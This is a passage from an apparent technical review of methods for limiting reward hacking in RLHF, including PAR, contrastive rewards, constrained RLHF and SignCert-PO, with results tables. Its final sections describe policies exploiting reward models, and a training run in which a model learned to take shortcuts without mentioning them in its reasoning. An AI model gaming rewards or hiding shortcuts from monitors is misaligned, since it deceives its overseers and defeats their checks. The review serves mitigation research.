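Ordinary PPO collapsed completely. When asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, its final policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". But every method produced a good checkpoint during training, and PAR's was no better than the others. PAR's benefit is that it gives developers a much wider window in which to stop training safely. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, PAR held up while the two next-best methods declined. They still expect hacking to appear if training continues long enough. They also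 claim that PAR leads by at least 5 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the results table shows a lead of 3.8 points over the runner-up, or 4.4 without length control.

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running average, so the upper limit rose as the policy found higher-scoring exploits. PAR, which compares every response with a fixed reference, reduced hacking, and so did a fixed upper limit on the score.

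The theory behind PAR is less convincing than the experiments. One theorem bounds the variance of returns by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite at the $\gamma = 1$ used in the experiments. A simpler argument still gives a finite bound, since a final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. Another theorem establishes that the sigmoid gives the least noisy reward among those that equal the preference probability on average, but not that the preference probability is the right thing to maximise.

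GRPO didn't show reward hacking in the same setting, and PAR improved it only slightly. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic, since extreme rewards can destabilise one. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of five keeps every advantage at or below 2.

### Subtracting a baseline score

PAR adds a sigmoid to an earlier idea. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model before PPO began. They then subtracted the average score of these responses from each score during training:

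$$r_{\text{contrastive}} = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,y_j^{\text{base}})$$

Subtracting the scores of baseline responses to the same prompt cancels any offset shared by all the scores for that prompt, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. An accurate critic would also learn to subtract such offsets, but it needs time and data to do so. The undeserved points a response gains from an exploit remain in full unless the baseline responses use the same exploit.

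Shen and colleagues also argue that contrastive rewards reduce the influence of prompts on which the reward model is uncertain. Suppose a binary reward has a false-positive rate of $c_0$ and a false-negative rate of $c_1$. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and the baseline with probability $q$, the average contrastive reward is

$$(1 - c_0 - c_1)(p - q)$$

The first factor is $J$, the measure that Rad and colleagues used for noisy checkers. It scales the training signal with or without a baseline, so the reduced influence of noisy prompts doesn't come from subtracting the baseline.

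Shen and colleagues tested their method with PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4 compared the answers, and people decided cases where it called a tie or contradicted itself. On about 100 prompts per task, their method's win rate against ordinary PPO exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 points for harmlessness and 28 for summaries. For helpfulness, the margin was 18.5 points in one table and 23 in another, but the second figure is probably a copying error because its whole row matches that of a different comparison.

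The measured improvement depended on which public reward model scored the responses. On HH-RLHF, the new policy beat ordinary PPO in 54.4% of comparisons under one reward model and 77.2% under another. The team also dropped PPO's usual reward scaling, which had slowed learning, so part of the improvement may come from that change.

A more direct way to handle random errors is to estimate how often they occur and undo their average effect. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) treats them as random flips and corrects the rewards to make the gradient unbiased. The standard correction for such flips replaces a reward $r$ with $(r - c_0)/(1 - c_0 - c_1)$, where $c_0$ is the chance that a true 0 is recorded as 1 and $c_1$ is the chance that a true 1 is recorded as 0. With $c_0 = 0.2$ and $c_1 = 0.1$, rewards of 1 and 0 become 1.14 and −0.29. If the error rates are the same everywhere, the correction only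 shifts and stretches the rewards, and a version of PPO that rescales its advantages would largely cancel the effect. The correction can matter more when some prompts have noisier rewards than others, but it can't fix the errors of a judge that always accepts the same trick.

### Stopping at a target reward

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, several methods began to fail when the average proxy reward reached about 6. If developers knew this threshold in advance, they could tell PPO to reach it and go no further. Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this by making the policy stay as close as possible to the reference model while its average proxy reward equals a target $\tau$. As Dai and colleagues explain, the usual way to solve such a problem is to add a multiplier $\mu$:

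$$\max_\pi\; \mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tau\big) - \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training raises $\mu$ when the reward is below the target and lowers it when the reward is above. For a positive $\mu$, dividing the objective by $\mu$ gives the ordinary objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/\mu$. In effect, the method adjusts $\beta$ until the policy reaches the target reward.

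Finding the target is the hard part. Dai and colleagues trained PPO without a KL penalty and looked for the point at which the gold reward stopped rising with the proxy. Developers without a gold reward model would need human ratings to find that point. A target for the average reward also can't distinguish a policy whose responses all score 6 from one whose responses are half ordinary answers scoring 4 and half exploits scoring 8. This may be why the gold reward kept changing in their test even while the proxy stayed near its target. Their test used a single learned reward model, whereas the original work combined several rule-based rewards.

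Some constraints don't limit overoptimisation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum thresholds for secondary goals such as safety. These thresholds can stop PPO from sacrificing safety for helpfulness, but they don't stop it from exploiting either reward.

### Would a small change flip the advantage?

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate for each response whether the reward model has the sign of the advantage right. They determine how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign, and give the response less weight if a small change is enough.

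As in HARVE, $w$ holds the last layer's weights and $h$ is the model's internal representation of a response. When the baseline is the group average, the advantage of response $j$ is $A_j = w^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average representation in the group. Changing $w$ by a vector of length $\epsilon$ can change this advantage by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest change that flips the sign is therefore

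$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

and the method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and two responses both lie at a distance of 2 from the average. The first has an advantage of 1.0, so $\Delta = 0.5$ and it keeps 60% of its weight. The second has an advantage of 0.2, so $\Delta = 0.1$ and its weight is −1, which means training makes it less likely. In the main test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that 40% of the responses in each batch had their updates reversed. If the original signs of those updates were right even slightly more than half the time, ignoring these responses ought to be safer than reversing them.

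The method barely reduces the weight of an exploit with a large advantage. An exploit with an advantage of 10 and a distance of 4 from the average keeps 92% of its weight. In practice, the weights depended much more on the size of the advantage than on the distance, so the method resembles a soft version of PF-PPO that gives less weight to middling responses. Weighting by the size of the advantage alone gave a win rate of 54.3% on Reddit summaries, compared with 60.0% for the full method.

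All training used Dr. GRPO. The table shows win rates against reference answers at the end of training, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
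| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO did best in two of the three columns and added almost no training time. Its 39-point lead over Dr. GRPO in the first column is mostly due to Dr. GRPO collapsing late in training. At its best checkpoint, Dr. GRPO reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Both methods collapsed with a very weak KL penalty of 0.001. The gain was smaller with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, at 89.0% against 87.3% in a single run. The researchers chose every method's settings using the gold reward model, which developers wouldn't have.

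PPO would need a different calculation, because each token has its own advantage and these advantages can differ in sign within one response. Ono and colleagues give an approximate formula for PPO but don't test it.

### How a policy can game a penalty

Subtracting points for a known exploit can fail, because the penalty depends on detecting the exploit and the policy can learn to hide it instead of abandoning it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

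Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and mentioning the shortcut incurs a 2-point penalty. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it then earns −1, while taking it silently still earns 1, more than an honest attempt. PPO would therefore train the policy to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

The penalty also removed evidence, because developers who read the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and might have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can avoid losing this evidence by penalising the shortcut itself, for example with hidden tests, and using the reasoning only for monitoring.

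### Choosing by the kind of error

| Method | Where it assumes the reward is wrong | Tested with | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF-PPO | In the middle of the range | PPO, 6.7B and 7B | PPO, DPO and its variants, imitation of the best responses |
| PAR | At the top of the range | PPO, 2B | PPO and seven other remedies |
| Contrastive rewards | In offsets shared by all responses to a prompt | PPO, 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, PPO, DPO |
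| Constrained RLHF | Above a known average reward | PPO, 7B in Dai and colleagues' test | PPO |
| SignCert-PO | Where a small change to the last layer flips the advantage | Dr. GRPO, 1B to 6.9B | Dr. GRPO, ensembles, AdvPO |

PF-PPO and PAR make nearly opposite assumptions, but both could be right at different stages of the same run. Early on, most errors are close to random and a very high score usually means a good answer. Later, the policy may have learned to produce the responses that the reward model overrates most. None of these papers compares PF-PPO, PAR and contrastive rewards with one another, so developers have to choose based on the errors they find.

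Trusted raters could test which assumption holds by grading a sample of low-, middle- and high-scoring responses at several checkpoints. If quality keeps rising up to the highest scores, filtering is reasonable. If it falls at the top, the filter would select exploits for PPO training, and a bounded reward is safer. But a bound doesn't correct the ranking when the reward model scores an exploit above a good answer, so if such cases become more common, that is a reason to stop training or replace the reward model.
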